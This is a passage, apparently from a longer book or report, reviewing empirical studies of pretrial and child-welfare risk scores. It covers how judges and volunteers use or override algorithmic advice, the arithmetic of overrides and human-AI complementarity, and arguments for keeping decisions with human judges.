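The trial may also understate the PSA's effect on Hanson. He told the researchers that as he got used to the system, he became better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. He could also look up criminal records on the court's computer. If his guesses influenced his decisions, the cases without a printout don't show how he would have decided had the county never adopted the PSA.

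In the first year's data, the types and amounts of bail varied less when Hanson had the printout, and the effect was strong. This might count as a benefit even though accuracy didn't improve, because defendants have some reason to care about consistency for its own sake.

### Following the score automatically, or asking a language model

The PSA alone did not set bail for any defendant in the trial. To estimate what would have happened if it had, Ben-Michael and colleagues needed to look only at cases in which Hanson disagreed with the recommendation. They could see from records how defendants behaved when he gave a signature bond despite a recommendation of cash bail. But when he set cash bail despite a recommendation of a signature bond, they couldn't observe how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond, so they calculated the best and worst possible results and reported a range.

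Even with this uncertainty, following the recommendations automatically would have produced substantially more false positives than Hanson's decisions did. The difference in false negatives was generally too small to be sure of. Whether Hanson did better overall therefore depends on how bad an unnecessary demand for cash is compared with a false negative. For missed court dates, his decisions were clearly better if one false positive is at least 1.63 times as bad as one false negative. For violent arrests, the threshold was 0.35. Below those values the result was uncertain, and the recommendations were not clearly better than his decisions at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

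Part of this failure came from the county's policy rather than the PSA's predictions. In the group without printouts, the Decision-Making Framework recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, and Hanson set it for 25%. A system that recommends cash bail more often will usually produce more false positives, even if it ranks people equally well. Hanson paid little attention to the framework, which he suspected came from a debate about community standards rather than from evidence.

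Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts that go into the PSA and asked for a yes-or-no decision on cash bail. Its decisions were also harsher than Hanson's, with substantially more false positives in every group of defendants.

This result is weak evidence about language models that read case files. Llama 3 did not receive the police officer's account or anything the lawyers said, so it had to make a numerical prediction from a short list of facts, without any training on local outcomes. It is also a much older model than GPT-5, which did well with parole transcripts in Laqueur and Copus's small study.

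The researchers looked for the best simple rule for when to show Hanson the PSA, judging each rule by new arrests. The rule they found was to show it only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present. This would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

### Sixty-two judges in another city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm they were free to overrule. The study covered 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had developed its own risk tool, which gave each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for people with a new-arrest score of 6, about 16% of the cases.

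Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. To evaluate these overrides, Angelova and colleagues had to separate bad predictions from strictness. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 16% of those released miss court or get arrested. The researchers compared that 16% with the rate if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does, but jails more of them than it recommends, will match the tool on this test.

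Some of the people in that lowest-scoring 80% were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. As in New York, though, judges worked shifts, which made the assignment of cases close to random. Some judges released nearly everybody with scores below a given level. The researchers plotted release rates against misconduct rates across judges and extended the line to 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that level had been released.

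On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the tool's would have been at the same release rate. Sixty-nine percent of the judges would have done better by picking at random whom to release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automatic decisions at the same release rates would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year.

The percentages are imprecise. The 90% has a standard error of 6.1 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 100%. At 100%, no judge in the city would have beaten the tool. The 69% could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%.

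Differences in skill between the judges are better established. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they accounted for statistical noise, so the differences weren't just luck. A judge's experience, sex, race, politics and legal training didn't predict skill, but judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than others to be in the better-performing group.

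### What the better judges used

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for people with similar records and scores. Angelova and colleagues therefore looked at information that the judges had and the tool did not. Judges in this city usually made their decisions before the hearing, based on a written report, so the researchers could read most of what the judges had seen. Besides the facts used by the tool, the report described the charges, where the defendant lived and any special concerns of the pretrial officer, such as a threat to a victim or signs of mental illness.

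The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions using only the facts the tool had. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the information the tool lacked was helping them. The other judges did worse than their model, as Kleinberg and colleagues had found for New York's judges as a whole.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct, and too little to the pretrial officer's concerns, which predicted it better. After hearing the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail people with low scores in unrelated cases, without any detectable improvement in misconduct rates. In a survey, they said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental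 health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail, and were more likely to order counselling or treatment instead of demanding money.

These findings support the broken-leg argument for some judges and some facts, but the researchers call them suggestive. Their "high-skill" group includes any judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool, so a judge who is 80% likely to do worse still qualifies. The comparison therefore shows what distinguished better judges from worse ones, which may not be what allows a person to beat a formula.

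The tool could also use some of the useful private information. A pretrial officer had already recorded the special concerns on the report, so the city could follow Meehl's approach by adding them to the tool as items and testing whether the forecasts improve.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Automatic decisions would have been worse than the judge's in Dane County, but better than those of most judges in the mid-Atlantic city. The studies differ in almost every way that could affect these results.

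| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | PSA, built from cases across the US | Built and tested on local defendants |
| People deciding | Mostly one commissioner | 62 judges |
| Information at the hearing | Police account, prosecutor and defence lawyer | Written report; prosecutor almost never present |
| Decision | Signature bond or cash bail | Release or detention |
| Comparison | Each at its own level of strictness | Judge and tool at the same release rate |
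| Unobserved outcomes | Range of possible results | Estimate from lenient judges |

The tool probably matters a lot. In Dane County, the PSA's missed-court score barely separated people who attended court from people who didn't, whereas the city's scores predicted misconduct nearly as well as the more sophisticated type of model Kleinberg and colleagues had built for New York. Hanson may also be an unusually good judge, or may have benefited from hearing lawyers on both sides.

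A difference in strictness between a judge and a tool can by itself reverse the result of comparing them. In an invented example, 20 of 100 defendants would miss court. A judge sets cash bail for 25 people, including eight of the 20, so she makes 17 false positives and 12 false negatives, or 29 errors. A tool recommends cash bail for 36 people, including 12 of the 20, so it makes 24 false positives and eight false negatives, or 32 errors, three more than the judge. But if the tool had flagged only the 25 people with its highest scores, and ten of them were among the 20, it would have made 25 errors, four fewer than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method would favour the judge in this example, and Angelova and colleagues' method would favour the tool.

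Both methods are valid. A county considering whether to follow its existing recommendations automatically needs to know how they would perform at their current strictness, while one that could change the threshold needs to know whether judges or the risk scores rank defendants more accurately.

The two studies also differ in how much they assume about missing outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues relied only on the design of the trial, while Angelova and colleagues had to assume that the trend among lenient judges continues to a release rate of 100%. If they had not used the random assignment of judges, their data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool. Their main result held under several other ways of estimating the trend, including one that extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone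 else. Under that method, at least 87% of judges did worse than the tool.

Finally, the trial mainly compared decisions made with the score to decisions made without it, and the city study includes no decisions made without it. The city's judges may have been even worse before the tool arrived. Giving judges a score could change very little even if letting the tool decide would change a lot, so both main findings could be true of the same courthouse.

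### Recommendations that shield judges from blame

A risk score gives a judge an estimate of how likely an outcome is. A recommendation to release the defendant can affect her differently, because she also learns that somebody else thinks she should do so. In Kentucky, researchers could separate the two effects. Bail judges there were already receiving risk predictions in June 2011, when they also began to receive a recommendation not to set money bail for people with low or moderate scores. They received no recommendation in high-risk cases.

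Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared how decisions changed in cases with and without a recommendation. Decisions not to set money bail became about 50% more common in the cases with one, a rise of 10 to 15 percentage points. The recommendation was based on a prediction judges already had, so it should have had no effect if they cared only about information. The relative increase in these decisions was about the same for people just below the cut-off for high risk, who were nearly identical to people just above it.

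Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges "reputational cover". If a judge releases a man without money bail and he commits a violent crime, her mistake is visible. If she was following a recommendation, some of the blame goes to the legislature that introduced it. McLaughlin and Spiess had proposed a similar idea in a 2022 theoretical model, in which a recommendation can change a decision-maker's preferences as well as her beliefs.

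The Kentucky results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody measured blame. Judges may have treated the recommendation as a default and departed from it only when they had a reason, which would save effort in a busy court. They may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes. The mid-Atlantic results count against any theory that fear of blame explains everything. Judges there released defendants in more than half of the cases where the tool recommended detention, although that choice exposes a judge to about as much blame as any.

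If the risk score of the man in the invented bail hearing led to a recommendation to release him, a judge worried by his threatening messages would have an excuse to set that worry aside. She would not have that protection if she had to justify the release by her own reading of the messages.

In Kentucky, Black defendants also benefited less from the recommendations than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient advice. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the reform in 2018, had already found that such local differences could widen racial gaps. A tool that gives the same advice about two people can therefore still increase inequality if judges don't follow that advice equally often.

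Albright cites a similar pattern in Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's research on risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. Judges could be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. They also responded to the scores differently depending on the defendant's age. The age difference is harder to interpret than the racial one, because a judge may accept the forecast and still think that a young man deserves less punishment. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by studying bail decisions in a place where the law let judges consider only the risk of misconduct.

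### Do judges rely too much on scores, or too little?

In the field studies, risk scores influenced judges' decisions, but judges still sometimes overrode the recommendations. This fits neither the fear, common among critics of risk scores, that judges will follow them blindly nor the frequent complaint from supporters that judges ignore them. Hanson moved about six points towards the PSA's recommendations but still disagreed with a quarter of them. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate fell by nearly 14 points at the score where the advice changed from release to detain, but judges overrode 18% of all recommendations.

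As with the Spanish police and VioGén, agreement rates can't show whether this is the right amount of reliance. The same judge can rely on the tool too much in some cases, by following it when better evidence shows that it is wrong, and too little in others, by overriding it when it is right.

Mistakes in the advice offer a cleaner test of whether judges rely on it, because nobody has a good reason to follow an arithmetic error. In 2012, Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied such mistakes in applying sentencing guidelines, which also give judges a recommendation calculated from a form. According to Albright, they found that when somebody had miscalculated the recommendation, the sentence moved in the direction of the mistake. At least some judges were therefore relying on the form when their own reading of the case should have warned them of the error.

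For bail, the better evidence is that judges relied too little on risk scores, or at least overrode them in the wrong cases. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges would have released a safer group of people if they had adjusted only the threshold and made no overrides. That doesn't mean judges elsewhere should defer more. Hanson, for example, would have set a lot of unnecessary cash bail if he had always followed the recommendations he was given.

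PBS Wisconsin described a Dane County hearing that shows why a single decision is hard to classify. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them for allegedly throwing his fiancée to the floor, punching her and taking her phone when she called 911. He had also missed a court date. The prosecutor wanted $300 cash bail. Asmus, the official in charge, called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond. Using the score to break a tie is sensible if it predicts well in close cases. But the score couldn't show whether this man was a danger to his fiancée, which may have been what Asmus most needed to know.

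Judges are unlikely to learn from experience whether a score is helping them. Hanson called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed that it had improved his decisions. In December 2019, before there were results to share, one of the researchers asked him what he would say if the PSA turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crimes or time in jail. He said he would be "astonished".

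## When a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone

Courts that adopt a risk score usually hope that the judge and the tool together will decide better than either would alone, since the tool draws on statistics from thousands of cases and the judge knows the details of this one. This is called complementarity. Suppose a judge predicts correctly in 62% of cases, a tool in 70%, and the judge with the tool's advice in 67%. The tool has helped the judge, but the court would have got more predictions right by following the tool alone. To achieve complementarity, the judge and tool together would have to be right in more than 70% of cases.

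If a court must have a judge, a rise from 62% to 67% is worth having, but it doesn't show that the judge makes the predictions more accurate.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Take a tool that makes yes-or-no forecasts, and assume that both kinds of error are equally bad. A judge overrides the tool in a share *q* of all cases, and the tool was right in a share *p* of the cases she overrides. Each override turns a correct forecast into a mistake or a mistake into a correct forecast, so accuracy in those cases goes from *p* to 1 − *p*. Across all cases, accuracy changes by

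*q*(1 − *p*) − *qp* = *q*(1 − 2*p*).

The change is positive only if *p* is below one half, so overriding helps only where the tool is wrong more than half the time.

Suppose the tool is right in 70 of 100 cases and the judge overrides it in 20 cases chosen at random. The tool was probably right in about 14 of those 20, so she loses 14 correct forecasts and gains 6, and accuracy falls to about 62%. If she instead overrides it in 20 cases where it is right only 40% of the time, she loses 8 and gains 12, and accuracy rises to 74%.

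A judge who overrides the tool whenever she disagrees with it will be exactly as accurate as if she had never seen its forecast. To do better than both the tool and her own unaided judgement, she has to override only some of the forecasts she disagrees with. Her overall accuracy matters less than whether she can tell when she is right and the tool is wrong. Even a judge who is less accurate than the tool can improve on it if she overrides it only in the rare cases where a fact it doesn't account for makes its forecast wrong (a "broken leg").

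If one kind of error is worse than the other, the break-even point rises for one kind of override and falls for the other. Suppose a court thinks that releasing someone who then misses court (a false negative) is three times as bad as detaining someone who would have attended (a false positive). A judge who changes "will attend" to "will miss court" risks the less serious error to avoid the more serious one, so she only needs to be right more than 25% of the time. For the opposite change, she needs to be right more than 75% of the time. In general, if a false negative is *k* times as bad as a false positive and *p* is the probability that the algorithm's forecast is right, overriding a low-risk forecast helps when *p* is below *k*/(1 + *k*), and overriding a high-risk forecast helps when *p* is below 1/(1 + *k*).

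The tool's threshold should reflect the same value of *k*. Otherwise, many useful overrides will only correct for a badly chosen threshold, a problem the court could fix more easily by changing the threshold.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together did the same task. The researchers converted the 370 resulting comparisons to Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

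On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as a judge does when deciding between release and detention. In tasks such as writing or making images, the pairs did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.19), but the gain could have been due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

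The result depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. Combining them produced a gain when people were better (*g* = 0.46) and a loss when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same procedure for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. In the override formula, such people have a lower *p*.

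If this pattern holds in court, letting judges override a formula should reduce accuracy on the numerical questions where formulas do better than judges. The mid-Atlantic bail judges fit this pattern, but the Dane County commissioner fits it less well, because he seems to have done better than the PSA's recommendations and didn't noticeably improve when he saw them.

An average over such different experiments is also weak evidence about any particular court. Real differences between the experiments, rather than chance, accounted for 98% of the variation in results, and much of that variation remains unexplained. The comparison is a little unfair to the pairs, because whichever partner scored higher alone will sometimes have done so by luck. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate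 parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but with only four comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

### Whether people learn when to trust the advice

Someone who never finds out whether the AI was right can't learn when to override it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is why the average result looks so poor. They re-examined the 74 studies behind the pooled results and found that only ten told participants the correct answer after each case. In a typical study, participants had one session, no practice and about 30 cases.

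The ten studies with feedback provided 98 of the 370 comparisons. In those 98, the person and algorithm together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), while in the rest they did worse (*g* = −0.17). The estimated difference between the two sets of comparisons was 0.34, but the plausible range was −0.01 to 0.69, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

The contrast was sharper in studies that explained the AI's answers. With explanations and feedback, *g* was 0.30, although that figure came from only 24 comparisons and its range included zero. With explanations but no feedback, *g* was −0.31. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. It may help more with them because an explanation gives people something to check. If they are told that the AI flagged a review for its excited tone, feedback over a number of cases can show them whether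 excited reviews really are fake.

None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that provided it may have had better results for other reasons. Two earlier experiments on criminal justice compared people with and without feedback, and feedback did not help people use the algorithm in either experiment.

### Volunteers with a pretrial risk score

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, built a pretrial risk tool from the records of 47,141 released defendants. Its AUC was 0.66, similar to the AUCs of tools that courts use. They asked 1,156 online volunteers to estimate the chance that each of 40 defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. The volunteers saw the five facts the tool used, plus the defendant's race and sex.

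The score for each estimate was 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average score for most of the randomly assigned groups.

| What the volunteer saw | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No advice | 0.750 |
| Tool's estimate alongside the case | 0.774 |
| Tool's estimate, then the outcome after each case | 0.751 |
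| Tool's estimate only after giving their own, which they could then revise | 0.782 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 |

Volunteers did best when they had to make their own estimate before seeing the tool's. This closed about 60% of the gap between the unaided score and the tool's, compared with 46% when they saw the advice alongside the case. Their first estimates were also better than those of volunteers who got no advice, which suggests that they had learned something from seeing the tool's answers in earlier cases. No group matched the tool, although every volunteer who saw its estimates could have done so by copying them.

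The best of these scores is not very impressive. Answering 50% every time earns 0.750, the same as the unaided volunteers scored. About 32% of the defendants in the sample missed court or were arrested, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78, nearly as much as the best group. The volunteers may have improved mainly because the tool showed them how common failure was, rather than because they got better at judging which defendants would fail.

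Feedback cancelled the benefit of the advice. Right after the first case, many volunteers started giving more extreme estimates, especially 0%. They had seen that each defendant either failed or didn't, and seem to have begun guessing outcomes instead of estimating chances. Berger and colleagues found that feedback went with better results mainly when people also got explanations. Green and Chen didn't test that combination, so the two findings don't flatly contradict each other. But Green and Chen's result shows that feedback can mislead people when the outcome is partly luck. A defendant with a 30% risk of missing court will usually attend, and an estimate of 30% will look wrong whether or not he does.

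The volunteers also judged the advice poorly. Their confidence didn't track their accuracy, and in the pretrial task they never relied on the tool more when its estimates were better. They moved about halfway towards the tool's estimate for Black defendants but only 12% of the way for white defendants when that estimate was higher than people's usual one and was shown alongside the case. This gap shrank by about four-fifths when volunteers gave their own estimate first. Green and Chen had reported a similar racial bias in *Disparate Interactions* (2019).

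In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked people for yes-or-no predictions about 50 of the Broward County defendants. Most of the 103 participants in their first study had served on a jury. Participants made a prediction, saw the forecast of an algorithm that was right 68% of the time, and could then change their answer. They changed only 390 of 5,150 predictions, and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%.

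After seeing the algorithm's advice, participants still departed from it in 22.7% of cases, and their accuracy was 6.4 percentage points lower than the algorithm's alone. The override formula implies that the algorithm was right in about 64% of the cases they overrode. It was right in 68% of all cases, so participants did hardly better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random.

Telling a new group the outcome after every case had no discernible effect on their predictions, though the group had only 20 people. Paying people for correct answers didn't help either, but paying them to agree with the algorithm raised accuracy to 64.5%. A court would be unwise to copy this, because a judge rewarded for agreeing would have a reason not to look for facts the algorithm lacks.

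Neither experiment gave people any such facts, apart from race and sex. The volunteers saw a short description containing little that the algorithm didn't already use. The results are therefore good evidence that people shouldn't second-guess a formula using the formula's own inputs, but much weaker evidence about whether a judge who has read a defendant's messages should second-guess it.

### Child-welfare workers and the wrong scores

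A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a better test of people who have information the tool lacks. The county's child-welfare hotline had introduced a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk of later trouble, such as a child's removal from home. Call workers used the score to help decide whether to send someone to investigate. For a time, the system calculated some of the inputs wrongly, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

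In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers did. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, which workers needed a supervisor's approval to override. They sent 66% of the calls with that label for investigation, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake.

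The workers had listened to the caller, and they could open the administrative records that supplied the tool's inputs. If the faulty system counted no earlier reports about a family, a worker could see that there had been several. The workers had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and staff who had only ever worked with the scores might not have noticed the errors.

The study shows that workers could often tell when the tool had miscalculated a score. Whether they could tell when a correctly calculated score was a bad forecast is a separate question, and closer to what a judge needs to do. De-Arteaga and colleagues have some evidence on this. When investigators visited families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but too low, they opened a case for more than half, compared with 15% of other families in the same range. But opening a case is an official's decision, not a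 record of harm to a child. The workers were less successful with scores that were too high, which they mostly failed to discount unless the score was in the top range.

Even so, this result is more encouraging than the volunteers', and the most likely reason is that the workers could look up further information. A bail judge who sees two missed court dates listed and can open the court file might find that one of them belongs to someone else.

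### Combining the estimates without an argument

In all these studies a person saw the advice and decided what to do with it. A court could instead get separate estimates from the judge and the tool and average them. Suppose the judge's estimates of risk typically miss the true figure by 20 percentage points and the tool's miss by 15, with neither tending to be too high or too low. If their errors are unrelated, the average will typically miss by 12.5 points (half the square root of 20² + 15²). The average is therefore more accurate than either estimate alone, even though the judge is less accurate than the tool.

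The benefit depends on the person and the algorithm making different mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their predictions will miss by about 16.6 points, and the court would have done better to use the tool alone. If a judge and a tool both rely mainly on age and criminal record, they will probably make many of the same mistakes.

The best-known example is face identification. Phillips and colleagues (2018) asked forensic examiners whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, and gave the same pairs to four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017. The newest algorithm scored higher than the typical examiner. Averaging its ratings with one examiner's gave more accurate answers than averaging the ratings of two examiners. Berger and colleagues describe complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, as well documented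 when researchers statistically combine their independent judgements.

Matching faces is a favourable case, though, because whether two photographs show the same person doesn't depend on anyone's future behaviour. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a less successful attempt for reoffending. Researchers found that online volunteers' predictions differed consistently from those of COMPAS, but couldn't use the differences to make better predictions. The volunteers' answers evidently contained little extra information. Judges with private information might contribute more.

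### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, followed up the pretrial experiment with a system that gives advice selectively. The person makes a prediction first. A second algorithm, trained on 6,250 earlier human predictions, then estimates whether the risk tool's prediction for this defendant is likely to be more accurate than this person's. If so, the person sees the tool's prediction and can revise their own. Otherwise, their first prediction stands.

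They tested it on 1,096 online volunteers, using the same 300 defendants and the same scoring rule as before. People who got no advice scored 0.719, those who always saw the advice after making their own estimate scored 0.770, and those who got selective advice scored 0.781. The tool alone scored 0.801. People also took advice more seriously when they received it less often. When the advice differed from their own estimate, people who got it selectively changed their answer to match the tool's estimate exactly 74% of the time, compared with 31% for people who always received it.

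Noti and Chen conclude that people with selective advice performed about as well as the tool, because they scored higher than it (0.622 against 0.602) on a second measure, which uses absolute error instead of squared error. But that measure rewards overconfidence, and someone who answered 0% for every defendant would have scored more than 0.67, higher than both the tool and the people. On the squared-error measure, which rewards honest probabilities, selective advice improved on constant advice but didn't produce complementarity.

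The training method may have the same weakness. It counted the person as more accurate whenever their estimate was closer to what happened. If 100 defendants each have a 30% chance of missing court, a tool that says 30% for all of them is exactly right, but a person who says 0% will be closer to the outcome in the 70 cases where the defendant attends. A system trained on such comparisons will tend not to offer advice when the person's estimate is low. That could be why, when the researchers treated any estimate above 30% as high risk, people with selective advice missed 51% of the defendants who went on to fail, while people who always saw the advice missed 42%. Those with selective advice also raised fewer false alarms, 23% against 38%, so a court's preference between the two systems would depend on which error it considered worse.

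Volunteers in the experiment who saw the advice every time began to imitate it, and almost stopped giving estimates of 0% because the tool never gave one. People without advice gave 0% in 10.5% of cases and were more accurate than usual when they did. Constant advice can therefore weaken the independent judgement that makes a person worth consulting, which is a concern for any court that uses scores for years. The racial gap in how far scores influenced people reappeared with constant advice but not with selective advice.

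### Which method suits which question

The table also includes two methods from earlier research. In Meehl's method, a person rates the evidence and a formula combines the ratings. The other method splits the work between the person and the algorithm, for example by leaving only the medium-risk cases to judges.

| Method | What it needs | Numerical prediction | Predictive fact-finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
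| Show the score, then let the person decide | A person who can tell when the score is wrong | Usually worse than a good formula alone | Risky if the score answers a different question |
| Person's estimate first, then the score | Time for two estimates | Better than showing the score first | Useful if a relevant score exists |
| Average separate estimates | Errors that differ | Promising if the judge has private information | Possible, but hard to check |
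| Advice in selected cases | Thousands of past estimates with known outcomes | Promising, but tested on volunteers | Rarely possible |
| Person codes evidence for a formula | Agreed ratings and recorded outcomes | Good for facts missing from the records | Good where officials can record the outcome |
| Split the work in advance | Knowledge of who is better at what | Good for very high and very low risks | Better to split by question than by case |

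For numerical prediction, a court has the data to find out what works. It can record the judge's estimate before she sees the score, wait for the outcomes of the people it releases, and calculate *p* for her overrides. Because of selective labels, it can do this only for her overrides from detention to release. If the tool is right in 65% of the cases she overrides because of a defendant's address, but in only 35% of those she overrides because of something in the pretrial officer's report, the court knows to discourage overrides based on address. It may also want to add the kind of fact she found in the reports to the tool.

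Predictive fact-finding rarely allows this, because without reliable records of outcomes nobody can calculate *p*, and a system can't learn when to advise a judge. Feedback can't help much either when it is missing or misleading. The remaining methods don't need many outcomes. The main ones are collecting each judgement before anyone sees anyone else's, and giving the person access to the underlying evidence. A language model and a judge could also each read the whole file and write down a probability. Averaging the two would help if they made different mistakes, but none of these experiments tested this, and a judge who read the model's answer first would probably shift their own estimate towards it.

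In the invented bail hearing, the judge would write down her own estimate of the chance that the man will miss court before looking at the score. If her estimate is higher only because he is young and has missed court twice, she should move towards the score, because it already counts both facts. If her estimate is lower because she has seen a hospital record for one of the missed dates, she has a reason to stay below the score. She should estimate the threat to his partner separately, using the messages and the neighbour's statement.

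## Reasons for a human decision that do not depend on accuracy, and where the law draws the line

Even if a court tried these methods and found that a formula or a language model still predicted better than its judges, with or without their help, many lawyers would object to letting it decide whether someone goes to jail. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), argue that machines decide in a different way from people, so comparing their error rates leaves out much of what matters. They are answering the usual case for automation, which they call the "Awful Human Argument", that people decide badly and so machines should decide instead.

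The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that algorithms remove "noise", meaning unwanted variation between decisions, and avoid the mental shortcuts that mislead people. Christopher Slobogin, another legal scholar, defended risk tools in *Just Algorithms* (2021) largely as a way to send fewer people to prison. Neither argument would justify letting an algorithm decide if a person had to make the decision for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Four such reasons come up repeatedly: the decision involves values, defendants deserve to be judged as individuals, they are owed reasons they can challenge, and someone has to answer for the result.

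### Deciding how much risk is too much

The argument from values has three steps:

1. A forecast doesn't settle whether to detain someone. The court also needs a threshold, and so has to decide how much risk justifies detention.
2. No amount of data can show where the threshold should be.
3. When a value choice can cost someone his liberty, a person with public authority should make it.

Defenders of algorithms can accept the first two steps, and most of them probably do. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whom Solove and Matsumi quote, wrote in 2020 that machine decisions were not yet appropriate where a decision has "ethical or normative components".

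The best objection is that a legislature could make the value choice once, for all cases. It could order courts to release anyone whose predicted risk of missing court is below 25%, and a computer could then apply the rule. Legislatures already do something like this when they set mandatory minimum sentences. Voters could see and debate a published threshold, and a defendant's liberty would no longer depend on whether his judge was strict or lenient.

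A single threshold won't suit every defendant, though, because detention harms some people more than others. By the same arithmetic as for overrides, if a missed court date is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary detention, detaining someone is the less harmful choice only when his risk of missing court is above 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 3 for most defendants, their threshold is 25%. Suppose that unnecessarily jailing a man who looks after his disabled mother would be twice as bad as unnecessarily jailing most other defendants. For him *k* is 1.5 and the threshold is 40%. If he and a defendant with the 25% threshold both have a 30% risk, the court should release him and detain the other defendant.

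The legislature could add a higher threshold for carers, but it would then need others for people who would lose a job or a place in a treatment programme, and it could never list every such case. This is the broken-leg problem again, applied to values instead of predictions. A judge can recognise that a particular detention would be unusually cruel even if nobody has written a rule about it. So the objection shows that a legislature could settle the ordinary cases, but someone would still need the power to make exceptions.

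Sentencing leaves even more to decide. Solove and Matsumi point out that there can be a correct answer to whether a person is guilty, but not necessarily to how long his sentence should be. That depends on what punishment is for and how much weight, if any, the chance of reoffending should have. The sentence can also change the risk that was supposed to justify it. Suppose a tool estimates that a burglar has a 40% chance of reoffending. Three years in prison might lower that chance if he learns a trade there, or raise it if he loses his home and makes friends with more serious criminals. The judge can't tell from the 40% figure which will happen.

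They also worry that a score draws attention to the part of the decision it measures. A court that has spent an hour on whether COMPAS predicts reoffending accurately may forget to discuss how much reoffending should matter. They cite a 2021 paper in which Green and Chen, who ran the experiments with online volunteers, similarly argued that better predictions may not lead to better decisions.

Even if we accept all this, the argument from values applies only to evaluative judgement, so it gives no reason for a judge to estimate a risk herself. She could leave the estimate to a formula and decide that 25% is too much for this defendant. The same division would work if the question were whether he will threaten a witness.

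### Treating a defendant as an individual

Eric Loomis, whose case went to the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016, objected to his COMPAS score partly because it came from data about other people. The objection is appealing because a court should judge a man on facts about him. A statistical tool bases its forecast on what happened to others with similar records, so using the forecast against him seems to punish him for what they did. On this view, a human judge can look at the man himself.

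But human predictions also generalise from other people. A judge who thinks a defendant is dangerous because he sent a threatening message is relying on a belief about what people who send such messages go on to do. She may never have stated or tested that belief, but without some belief of that kind she could not infer anything about his future conduct from the message. If 30 in 100 similar defendants will miss court, a defendant can fairly say that he may be one of the other 70, whether the 30% comes from a statistical tool or from a judge's experience.

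Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, which would be impossible if every case were unique. The uniqueness of each case is therefore a weak reason for refusing to compare one defendant with another. If no two people were ever in the same position, nobody could even complain that a judge had jailed a Black defendant and released a white one in the same position.

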